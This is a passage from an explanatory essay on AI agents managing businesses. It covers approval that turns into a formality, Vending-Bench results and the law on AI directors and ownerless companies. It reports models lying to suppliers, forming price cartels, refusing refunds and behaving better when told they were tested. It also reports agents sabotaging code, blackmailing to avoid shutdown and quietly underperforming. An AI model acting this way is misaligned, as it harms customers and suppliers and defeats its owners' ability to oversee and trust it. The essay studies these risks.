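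Dorsey and Botha say the change is in its early stages and expect parts of it to break. Their essay is a plan by a chief executive who had just made a very large cut in staff, and it is not evidence that the plan works.

### Amazon's warehouses and Amazon's code

Amazon has tested software that decides where warehouse staff should work. Business Insider described the tests in June and July 2026, using internal documents and Slack messages. One tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The documents included projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes those figures, saying they came from hypothetical models.

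Some warehouse managers ignored the software's recommendations or found ways around them. Soon after a pilot began, one wrote, "Please turn it off now and I'll explain later," and within minutes a product manager agreed to temporarily stop enforcing the system's decisions, according to Newmoney's *Amazon*. Managers objected that the software moved people away after dips in volume lasting only minutes, took them from critical areas, and left some with nothing to do while different systems synchronised, according to HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*. They also objected that it treated workers as interchangeable. One manager asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man called Henry was much better at chasing packages than Henrietta, who was 67 and weighed less than 100 pounds.

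Hayek thought a central planner would lack this kind of local knowledge. But the managers had other reasons to resist. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) reports that some wanted to keep extra staff in their own areas, and that Amazon's documents describe sites hiding labour hours by editing time records.

Amazon's planners concluded that it was not enough for software to advise managers. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," they wrote in a document quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*. They also argued that they could not measure the software's accuracy while managers kept overriding it. That complaint is reasonable, but solving the problem does not require permanent enforcement. Amazon could enforce the software's decisions on randomly chosen shifts, leave managers free on the others, and compare the results. The company told Business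 Insider that the story's premise was wrong, that it was piloting the tools at a small number of American sites, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions.

In March of the same year, after outages on Amazon's retail site, an executive named Treadwell told staff that the company would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems, Fortune reports. Junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to approve changes they had made with AI, according to Futurism.

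The formula can explain both choices. Sending a packer to the wrong station for a few minutes costs very little, and a manager approving a new plan every three minutes would have to review 160 in an eight-hour shift. But a bad change to the code can stop customers from buying anything. Competition may therefore push one company to remove people from some decisions and restore them to others, depending on how much an error would cost.

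### What slows the process down

The unreliability of AI agents is the most obvious obstacle to removing human managers, but it will probably fade first. In the interview experiment, technical problems affected 7% of the AI's interviews. Such failures justify human checks today, but the case for those checks weakens as the models improve. Liability could remain an obstacle for longer, since a firm that has to pay for the harm it causes gains more from preventing errors.

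Customers might also refuse to deal with AI managers. Jabarian and Henkel found little resistance among job applicants. When given the choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer, perhaps because it was available at once, and only 5% of those assigned to it ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. However, applicants knew that a person would make the decision, so the study does not show that they would accept a rejection from an AI.

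Managers who would lose authority to AI often help decide whether their firm adopts it. Chicago Booth reports that before the experiment, about 60% of PSG's recruiters expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality, and about half expected the people hired through it to leave sooner. Only 12% thought AI's effect on them would be generally positive. They may have been sincere, but if PSG had relied on their advice, it would have turned down a system that improved its results.

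Senior executives can overrule such objections from below, but they are unlikely to start by replacing themselves. Dorsey's plan abolishes middle managers but keeps the chief executive, and Zuckerberg's agent assists him. If competition shrinks management, middle managers will probably go well before senior executives, even if AI becomes equally good at both jobs. A board could replace a chief executive who resisted, although Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta.

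A new company has no existing managers to object to being replaced by AI. Skyfall AI avoids this problem in another way, by buying the businesses that its agents run. If firms like these prove good enough to take customers from established firms, resistance inside the established firms could delay the removal of human managers without preventing it.

### Approval that becomes a formality

A firm can also remove human judgement without removing any managers. To judge a proposal, a manager needs time to examine it, some information that does not come from the AI, and freedom to refuse. A firm can reduce any of these while the manager keeps the same title and still signs off on decisions.

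Someone who reviews 40 proposals in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If the AI produces 960 a day and the firm wants them all signed, the reviewer has 30 seconds for each. The share of errors caught, r, then falls towards zero, even though a named person still approves every decision.

PSG's recruiters still had a source of information that the AI did not control, the language test. When the AI conducted the interview, they gave more weight to the test and less to their interview score than when they interviewed applicants themselves. This suggests they were exercising judgement, which may be partly why they took so long. An executive who asks an AI agent for the facts and then approves the same agent's recommendation has no independent information to check it against.

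Small changes in procedure can reduce managers' freedom to reject software's decisions. IT之家 reports that Amazon began tracking managers' changes to the software's staffing plans more closely, before a planned move to enforce those plans. If managers must justify every override but not every agreement, some will accept plans they know are wrong. Managers could lose freedom in this way even while Amazon's statement that they make the final decisions remained true.

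A firm might keep paying people to approve an AI's proposals even if they catch almost no errors, because thirty seconds of a reviewer's time costs little and a human signature may reassure customers or give the firm someone to blame. A low rejection rate could mean either that the AI is very good or that the reviewers aren't reading its proposals. A firm could find out which by adding proposals with known errors to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

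## What an AI manager pursues, and for whom

If the people who approve an AI manager's proposals no longer examine them, the company will pursue whatever the AI manager is pursuing. Usually the owner has asked it to make a profit. For example, Anthropic told Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in its office, to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

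That instruction sets no deadline for the profit and no limit on the risks worth taking for it. Nor does it cover whether the shop may lie to a wholesaler, ignore a complaint or agree on prices with the shop next door. Human managers seldom need to ask, because the law forbids some of these things, custom rules out others, and conscience or fear of embarrassment prevents much of the rest. An AI manager has learned about the law and the customs, but whether it acts on them depends on habits instilled by its training, and its developer probably had other jobs in mind; Anthropic, for example, did not train a version of Claude specifically to run a shop.

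Longer instructions cover more situations but cannot cover all of them, just as no employment contract can. An AI manager can handle the remaining situations badly in three ways: by harming the owner to benefit customers, by harming everyone else to benefit the owner, or by sabotaging or neglecting the work, which benefits neither.

### Favouring the customer

Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave discounts so readily because its training to be helpful led it to act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This is plausible because an assistant's training mostly rewards it for satisfying whoever is typing. In a shop, that person is the customer, and the owner who pays for the discounts is not part of the conversation.

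The pattern was most expensive in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters were trying to exploit the agent. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Stricter instructions helped Anthropic curb the unwise discounts, so the generosity looks more like a default than a fixed aim. It is also the easiest of the three failures for an owner to notice, because it shows up in the accounts as lost money, whereas cheating a supplier makes the accounts look better.

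### Favouring the owner

Most of the evidence of cheating comes from two Andon Labs simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, an AI agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. In Vending-Bench Arena, the multi-player version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that firm. According to Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, it had also bought from competitors, but the claim won it a 40% price cut. In its review of the year, the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this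 months later, according to Futurism.

Later models have behaved in similar ways. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and was refused a discount to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

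GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from the suppliers who had sent them by mistake. Grok 4.7, Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 all refused refunds to customers. Opus 5 paid out just $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

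Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of those games. It identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing products between sellers. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model.

Claude Fable 5 did more to disguise what it was doing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes it ruling out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considering a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate that competitor's prices. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time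 in ten.

### What restrains an AI manager

Some models refuse to collude. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed to be motivated by the consequences instead. For example, it considered whether the simulation might punish it.

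The difference matters most when detection is unlikely. A manager restrained only by consequences will break a rule whenever

g > q × F

where g is the gain, q is the probability of detection and F is the penalty. If a cartel brings in an extra $500 and the fine is $10,000, such a manager joins as soon as it thinks the chance of detection is below 5%. A manager that objects to cartels as such stays out at any probability.

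Fable 5 would lie to suppliers and fix prices, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an action rather than on how much harm it does. If so, an owner who tests an AI manager with obvious frauds will overestimate its honesty.

The simulated setting could bias these results in either direction. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation, so it might treat real customers better. But peralice found that telling the later Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark made it cheat far less, which implies that it might treat real customers worse. The examples from real businesses are all milder. The AI managers of the San Francisco boutique and the Stockholm café both concealed that they were AIs when they expected this to help the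 business.

### Whether ruthlessness pays

According to etailment, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs has said that more ruthless models made more money in tests. The table compares balances from Andon Labs' leaderboard and its September report with the company's findings about each model's conduct. The balances come from runs without competitors, so they include no earnings from cartels.

| Model | Balance after one year, from $500 | Reported conduct |
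|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 | Invented quotes, joined cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 | Deceptive and power-seeking, joined cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 | No lies to suppliers seen |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

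The model that earned the most in the table was also the most honest. Fable 5 was among the least scrupulous, but it earned less than Opus 4.7 and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

Opus 4.8 is the best example in Petersson's favour, since it behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less. But most of its losses had little to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and it often left its machine mostly empty. It did much better when Andon Labs had it write less reasoning before acting, probably because long reasoning had been filling up its memory. Opus 4.7 also got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and honesty might partly explain that difference.

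So general competence seems to matter more than ruthlessness. A single lie can still be very profitable, as when Opus 5.5 saved 35 cents on every soda. A developer that trained models on the final balance in a simulation like this one would reward such lies along with good management. In a real business, a supplier might check the story with its competitor, and customers who can't get a refund may not come back. The sales formula that Andon Labs published for the first Vending-Bench has no term for a shop's reputation.

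### High prices without an agreement

AI managers may not need a cartel to keep prices high. Suppose two shops share a profit of M a week when both charge high prices. One of them could undercut the other and take nearly all of M for a week, but the other would then match the cut, and both would earn almost nothing from then on. Let δ be the value a shop places on a dollar of next week's profit compared with a dollar today. Keeping the price high is worth (M/2) / (1 − δ), and undercutting is worth M, so neither shop gains by cutting its price if

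δ ≥ 1/2

With n shops the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten shops. Human managers who change prices twice a year might not meet it, but AI managers that can respond to a rival within the hour easily would, because a dollar an hour from now is worth almost as much as a dollar now.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether language models would behave this way in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Two agents, both using OpenAI's GPT-4, sold competing products over 300 rounds. In each round they set their prices at the same time and then saw the results. They could keep notes but could not communicate with each other, and their instructions did not mention collusion. Prices still settled above the competitive level. In their notes, the agents often mentioned the risk of starting a price war, the threat on which the calculation above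 depends.

Small differences in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were higher when the instructions included a warning not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and lower when they included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. An owner could write the first version without intending to cheat customers. In the United States, agreeing to fix prices is a crime, but keeping prices high independently usually is not, so customers might have no remedy against two AI managers that kept prices high without communicating.

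GPT-4 is an old model, and a market with two sellers and a fixed demand formula is very simple, but the experiment shows that testing an AI manager on its own limits what an owner can learn. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that aligning each agent separately does not guarantee that the group will behave well. They cite research in which groups of agents developed strong collective biases even though the individual agents had none.

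Their argument applies more to markets than to teams within a firm. They distinguish agents that pursue separate interests, such as rival sellers, from a planner, an executor and a reviewer that all work towards one result. Their examples do not settle whether a company staffed by many agents would behave worse than the same company run by one. In Project Vend, adding an AI chief executive replaced many of the discounts with refunds, but this is only a hint. A proper test would give the same simulated business to one agent and to a team of fifty, then compare the profits and the number of lies.

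### Serving neither

An AI manager can also fail its owner without benefiting anyone it deals with. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models sabotaged code while acting as autonomous agents. In experiments reported a year earlier, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Case studies like these show that models can do such things, but they don't show how often models would do them in an ordinary firm.

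Neglect would be harder to spot than sabotage. Many ordinary businesses do things that a model might have doubts about, such as collecting debts, selling alcohol or planning redundancies. Suppose an AI manager completes 30% of the items in a difficult project it approves of, but only 20% in an equally difficult one it has doubts about, and does not mention the difference. Either result could pass for an honest attempt at a hard job. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance, the firm would need about 290 graded items from each kind of project, assuming the items were independent. Few management decisions are graded, and fewer still can be compared with an equally difficult decision of the other kind.

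An AI manager with hidden doubts could also investigate some projects thoroughly and others barely, then submit equally confident proposals for all. A boss who relied on its findings would struggle to tell which proposals were sound. Adding staff would not help if they were copies of the same AI, because they would probably doubt the same projects.

### The developer's influence

An owner gives an AI manager its instructions, but the developer has already shaped how the manager will interpret them. The developer can also replace the model. A human chief executive's character is fairly stable from year to year, but a company that accepts every new version of a model may get a manager with different scruples each time.

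Andon Labs' results show how much a manager's conduct can change from one model to another. Opus 5 joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The GPT models changed in the opposite direction. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers and GPT-6 Astra never lied, but GPT-6 Sol did. Sol is much cheaper to run than Astra and earns nearly as much, so an owner might well switch to save money and get a less honest manager without realising it.

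A firm could avoid unwanted changes by using an open-weight model, which it can download and run on its own computers for as long as it likes. One such model, GLM-5, came a close second in the simulated startups of YC-Bench. The developer would still have chosen the model's initial values.

The developer's interests may differ from the client's in more ordinary ways too. An AI manager that decides how much computing to buy also decides how much to pay its own developer. The San Francisco boutique's AI bill was about as large as its income, and a disinterested manager might have asked whether the shop needed so much AI. Nothing suggests that Luna's developer influenced the bill. But an owner has no easy way to check for a slight bias in the developer's favour, and a developer could instil one by accident, for instance by training the model mostly on examples that use its own tools.

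The conflict is sharper when rival firms use the same model. Suppose a third of the available models would agree to fix prices if a competitor suggested it. If four competing shops each pick a model independently, the probability that all four get one that would agree is 1 in 81. If they all pick the most popular model, the probability is 1 in 3, which makes a cartel 27 times as likely even though each owner made a reasonable choice.

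An AI manager may also be able to predict a rival that runs on the same model, because it can ask itself what it would do in the rival's place. Both agents in the GPT-4 pricing experiment used one model, so its results may apply more to this case than to a market where managers run on different models. The developer would not have to intend any collusion. Higher prices would benefit all of its clients in that market at the expense of their customers, who have no contract with the developer. But a developer that trained its model to reject collusion would remove the problem from every client firm at once, which no regulator could do with human managers.

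### The case for a scrupulous AI manager

An AI manager might commit less fraud than human managers do. People commit fraud to protect a bonus, hide a mistake or please a boss. An AI manager has no bonus or personal debts, although rewarding it for results in training may have given it something like the desire to protect a bonus.

An owner can also learn more about an AI manager before appointing it than about a human one. Andon Labs ran its models through six simulated years and then read their reasoning and notes, which supplied much of the evidence against them. An owner can't do this with a human candidate for chief executive, and a human shopkeeper who hid duplicate shipments would probably not write it down as a policy. This advantage could shrink if models learned to leave such thoughts out, and Fable 5's mention of "plausible deniability" is a reason for concern.

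Good conduct can also spread faster among AI managers than among human ones. A company has to teach each human manager to refuse to join a cartel, but once a developer has trained a model to refuse, every copy starts with that disposition. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that honesty need not cost the owner much, at least in a vending business.

Scruples can make an AI manager less useful to its owner or harder to supervise. It might, for example, have reasonable doubts about a task but act on them by quietly doing worse work. A human manager with the same doubts could object, resign or do the job badly, and an owner would much prefer one of the first two. The equivalent for an AI manager is to refuse openly and explain why, so that the owner can change the task or reassign it.

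Owners would also have to want such a manager. A cartel raises profits for every seller in it, and refusing a refund saves the shop money, so an owner who looks only at the final balance has little reason to replace an AI manager that does these things. Some owners would object on principle, but others would object only if they expected the harm to cost them money.

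## Whether the law allows a company without human managers

Whether the law lets an owner put an AI in charge of a business depends on the arrangement she wants. She could appoint the AI as a director or officer, or keep a human board that delegates nearly everything to it. She could also try to leave the company with no human owner, or ask for the AI to become a legal person, which could then own the business outright. In most countries an AI cannot be a director or a legal person, but a human board can delegate a great deal to it. Lawyers disagree about whether a company can have no human owner.

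### Who can be a director

Delaware's rule matters most in the United States, because 68% of Fortune 500 companies were incorporated there in 2022, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Section 141(b) of the state's General Corporation Law requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person", meaning a human rather than a company. The law professor Frank Fagan notes in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) that the same limit applies across American jurisdictions. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states follow, requires a board of "one or more individuals" and defines an individual as a natural person.

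British law is slightly less strict. Under section 155 of the Companies Act 2006, a company must have "at least one director who is a natural person", but other companies can fill the remaining seats. An AI cannot fill one because it is not a legal person, but a company whose decisions are made by an AI could, provided the board also has a human director.

Germany's Stock Corporation Act allows only natural persons with full legal capacity to serve on a company's management board (section 76(3)) or on the supervisory board that oversees it (section 100(1)). Kazakhstan has a similar rule, so the vote of SKAI, the AI on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, may be invalid.

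The rules on officers are vaguer. Section 142 of Delaware's law, which covers chief executives and other officers, refers to the "person" who holds an office but does not repeat the words "natural person". A court would probably not count software as a person. This matters little, since a board can let software do a chief executive's work without giving it the title.

### What a human board can hand over

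Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" allow the directors of a large company to meet a few times a year and leave the rest to others. They can delegate pricing, hiring, borrowing and the drafting of strategy, and nothing in the section requires the delegate to be a person. Directors must still do a few things themselves, such as approving a merger agreement, declaring a dividend and proposing a change to the charter.

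More generally, the courts allow a board to delegate its authority but not to abdicate it. In *Grimes v. Donald*, from the mid-1990s, a shareholder of DSC Communications objected to a contract that let the chief executive leave with a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably with his management. The Delaware courts agreed that directors cannot sign away their authority, but found that these directors had not done so, because they could still overrule him and accept that the company might have to pay. By that standard, a board that hands management to an AI has probably abdicated only if it has given up the ability to switch the AI off. A harder case would be a board that can switch the AI off but would lose its payroll, prices and supplier records by doing so.

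Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware directors must also make a good-faith effort to maintain a system that would alert them to serious lawbreaking. Fagan gives the example of a company whose software prepares tax returns and rereads the tax code to keep its advice up to date. The board might have to decide whether the software is accurate enough to update itself or whether human specialists should check its revisions. Once the software is better than the specialists, he argues, directors could meet this duty by making sure it stays better, which might take no more than confirming that it is up to date.

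But unlike an AI manager, a calculator has no aims. Fagan relies on an older Delaware ruling that lets directors trust their subordinates if the directors have good-faith reasons for confidence in them. Directors might struggle to show such reasons if they had read that GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers in tests, and the model they appointed then lied to the company's own suppliers.

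English law is similar. Section 173 of the Companies Act requires each director to exercise independent judgment. In a 1999 case that followed the collapse of Barings Bank from the trader Nick Leeson's losses, a judge held that directors who delegate a task still have a duty to supervise it.

These rules allow something very close to a fully autonomous corporation. A Delaware board can have a single member. That director could let an AI set prices, hire, borrow and choose markets, while she read its reports a few times a year, signed the documents that only a board can sign, and kept the power to remove the AI. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she would have full formal authority but very little real authority. A court would fault her only if she gave up her power or stopped paying attention, and usually only after something had gone wrong.

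### Owners who instruct the machine directly

Fagan argues that automation weakens the reason for separating ownership from control, an arrangement in which some people own a business and others run it. In his account, owners delegate because they cannot foresee everything. A manager told to buy materials at a fixed price would miss the chance to pay less when the market fell, and one told to take the lowest price might have to accept shoddy goods. So owners give managers discretion, and the law constrains it with duties of care and loyalty.

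When a decision is computable, the owner can work out the answer herself or have a machine do so continuously. Fagan expects companies to move these decisions into separate entities that follow detailed instructions in a charter, bylaws or a contract. Anyone in charge of such an entity would resemble a trustee, who protects property, more than a director, who makes business judgements. Courts would mostly ask whether that person had preserved the property and obeyed the instructions, and the duties of care and loyalty would matter less. Owners would regain some control, because their rules would determine what the business did.

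Fagan accepts that no corporation today operates without managerial discretion, since nobody can foresee every change. His argument fits a pricing formula well but current AI managers badly. Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco boutique, had to work out for itself how to make a profit. An owner who asks for that gives the AI as much discretion as she would give a human manager. But the legal duties that restrain a human manager apply to persons, and Luna is not a person. Delegating to an AI in this way widens the gap between ownership and control and removes the law's usual means of managing it.

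Fagan is more concerned with businesses whose owner nobody can identify. He imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers, takes payments and carries out its own contracts. If the record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter would keep running. An ownerless business like this could undercut its rivals because nobody would pay tax on its income. The economist Tyler Cowen describes a related case in which AI agents create further agents that no person asked for.

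Fagan thinks old property rules could determine who owns a software agent. If someone can trace the agent to its creator, the creator would own it and whatever it produced, much as a cow's owner owns its calf. If nobody can, the first person to gain access to the software and take custody of it would usually become its owner. The government could pay a bounty for capturing software that would otherwise not be worth the trouble.

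### The company whose last member leaves

Fagan's newsletter could lose its owner by accident. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone might create an ownerless company on purpose, using a limited liability company (LLC). The owners of an LLC, called members, need no board, and a contract called the operating agreement sets most of the company's rules. The construction works like this:

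1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program specifies, and to continue if it ever has no members.
3. She puts money or other property into the company.
4. She withdraws.

If the last step works, the company still exists, and the program determines what it does. The program controls a legal person without becoming one, and for most business purposes that control is as useful as legal personhood.

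It is doubtful whether the company survives the last step. Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, another template for state law, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But the Act also lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and Fagan points out that the 90-day rule is not among them. On a literal reading, the agreement can therefore override it. No agreement can remove a court's power to dissolve an LLC whose business is unlawful, but the Act provides for a member to apply for that order, and this company has no members.

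Other types of business are less suited to running without human managers. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, shareholders can unanimously abolish the board, but they then hold its power themselves. Two partners could bind a partnership to a program's decisions and then leave, but the law defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki treated Bayern's idea as a warning. In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), he argued that companies with no human controller would flourish first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. An AI could also trade under a registered company's identity without revealing that it was an AI. LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent this, because algorithms can control most types of company in most countries, companies can move their registration quickly, and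 governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. He also argued that because states compete for registrations, a state that banned such companies would mainly drive them elsewhere.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied the same year that Bayern had misread the LLC statutes and that they do not allow a company to pass to software in this way. A judge who agreed could cite the Uniform Act, which defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, because it is unclear whose agreement it would be once all the members have left. State laws also differ from the Uniform Act. Delaware's LLC statute dissolves a company without members unless someone joins within 90 days or another period set by the agreement. Fagan thinks existing law probably prohibits companies without human managers, although he considers the LLC the surest way to attempt one. No court seems to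 have ruled on a memberless company run by a program.

Most criminals would also have little use for this arrangement, because a founder who withdraws gives up her legal claim to the profits. A terrorist might not mind losing that claim, and neither would the tax avoider Cowen describes, who renounces ownership of an AI but keeps using its services.

LoPucki's point about how little governments know about who controls companies has held up better in America than in Britain. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Britain began requiring directors to verify their identities in November 2025.

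### What DAOs have already tested

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) tried to use blockchain programs instead of managers years before AI agents could run a shop. The best-known, The DAO, raised about $150 million in the cryptocurrency ether in the spring of 2016. Token-holders were to vote on which projects to fund, and a program would pay out the money. On 17 June an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the total.

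The attacker exploited an error in the order of two steps in The DAO's program. When a token-holder withdrew a balance of 100 ether, for example, the program sent the ether before reducing the balance to zero. The attacker had the ether sent to another program, which requested another withdrawal as soon as the payment arrived. Because the balance still stood at 100, The DAO's program paid again, and the cycle repeated.

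Programmers had warned about this type of flaw before the attack, but nobody had the authority to pause the fund, and changing its code required a vote that took at least two weeks. People outside The DAO rescued the money. In July, most of the Ethereum blockchain's users adopted a new version of its records in which the stolen ether went to an account where token-holders could recover it. A minority refused on principle and kept the old version running.

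The fixed code did exactly what its programmers had written, including their mistake, and could not respond when events showed that they had meant something else. An AI manager might have noticed the money leaving and stopped it. But people can also talk a flexible manager into bad decisions, as Anthropic's employees did when they persuaded Claudius to give them discounts. A fixed program could not have been persuaded to do that.

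Wyoming's legislators seem to have learned from The DAO. Their 2021 statute let founders register a DAO as an LLC, but it originally allowed an "algorithmically managed" DAO only if someone could update the underlying programs. Under that statute, a DAO dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. A second statute, passed in 2024, created a non-profit form for DAOs with at least 100 members. Both laws give legal personality to DAOs that have members, so neither creates the ownerless company that LoPucki feared.

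Many DAOs never registered anywhere, and some founders hoped that this would protect them from regulators. In 2021 the founders of bZeroX, a platform for trading with borrowed cryptocurrency, transferred control to what became Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator, sued the DAO in 2022 and delivered the papers through a chat box on its website and a post in its online forum. A federal judge in California accepted this method of delivery and held that the regulator could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose and no registered form. In June 2023 he ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and banned it from trading.

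Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO, which weakens the judgment as a precedent. It still suggests that a court will find someone or something that can be sued even when an organisation has no managers and no registration. However, the judge could point to token-holders who voted on the DAO's affairs, whereas Bayern's company would have only its registration and any money in its bank account.

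### Laws against AI persons and AI managers

Legislators can give legal personality to almost anything. In 2017, New Zealand's parliament gave it to the Whanganui River, with human guardians to act on its behalf. The same year, the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but by 2020 it opposed legal personality for AI.

Several American states have moved to rule it out in advance. The table gives the latest status found for each measure.

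| State | Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Acts of 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Denies AI legal personhood | Enacted |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 | Denies personhood; bars AI officers, directors and managers | In a House committee, April 2026 |
| Missouri | AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act | Denies personhood; bars AI officers, directors and managers | Senate committee hearing, March 2026; House version not yet at the floor |
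| Oklahoma | House Bill 3546 | Denies personhood | Filed, January 2026 |
| Kentucky | Bill request | Specifies that AI is not a person | Planned for the 2027 session |

The Ohio bill has drawn most of the attention, partly because it would also ban people from marrying an AI. According to FastDemocracy's bill tracker page, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025), the bill went to the House technology committee in October 2025 and had hearings in October and November. The Ohio House of Representatives' page, *House Bill 469*, showed no vote by April 2026. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the legislature's two-year term ends in December 2026.

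Supporters of bills that deny AI legal personhood mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software. Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, told Public Radio Tulsa (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that a maker of self-driving cars should not be able to shift responsibility for a crash onto the AI. But denying personhood to AI does little to prevent AI-run companies, because the company is already a legal person and the AI that runs it does not need to be one.

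Bills in Ohio and Missouri go further and would bar AI from management positions. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that Missouri's Senate bill would also stop an AI from owning property, and that the state's chamber of commerce objected to unclear definitions that could invite lawsuits. The objection has some force. Amazon has tested software that reassigns warehouse workers every few minutes, which is a manager's job, but nobody has appointed the software as a manager. A ban on appointments would still let software do a manager's work without the title. VITAL, the program that could block investments at a Hong Kong venture capital firm, was never legally a director and would probably have been lawful under either bill.

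A state's ban on AI managers may not reach companies registered in other states. American courts generally decide questions about a company's internal management under the law of the state where it is registered. If Delaware let an AI manage a company, Ohio might have to accept that arrangement even if it barred its own companies from doing the same.

### Argentina's human administrators

In a June 2026 Financial Times article, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a bill for "non-human corporations". Such a company could have human shareholders but would not need them, according to Mint's summary of the article in *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved*.

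Argentina's bill is less radical than its announcement suggested. Article 1 of the draft, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), still defines a company as one or more persons who contribute to a business. A Reuters analysis, CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, found that an "automated company" would need a human administrator to oversee it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, adds that it would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability.

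Readers of the bill disagree about whether it would let AI agents replace human directors. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the version sent to the Senate would have allowed this, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced changes that would require identifiable people to take responsibility for an automated company. The bill is still in the Senate.

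### A Delaware company that only an AI can manage

Delaware's proposal is the more radical of the two. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, for a 30-month trial. Legislators are likely to consider it when they return in January 2027, and passing it requires the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber.

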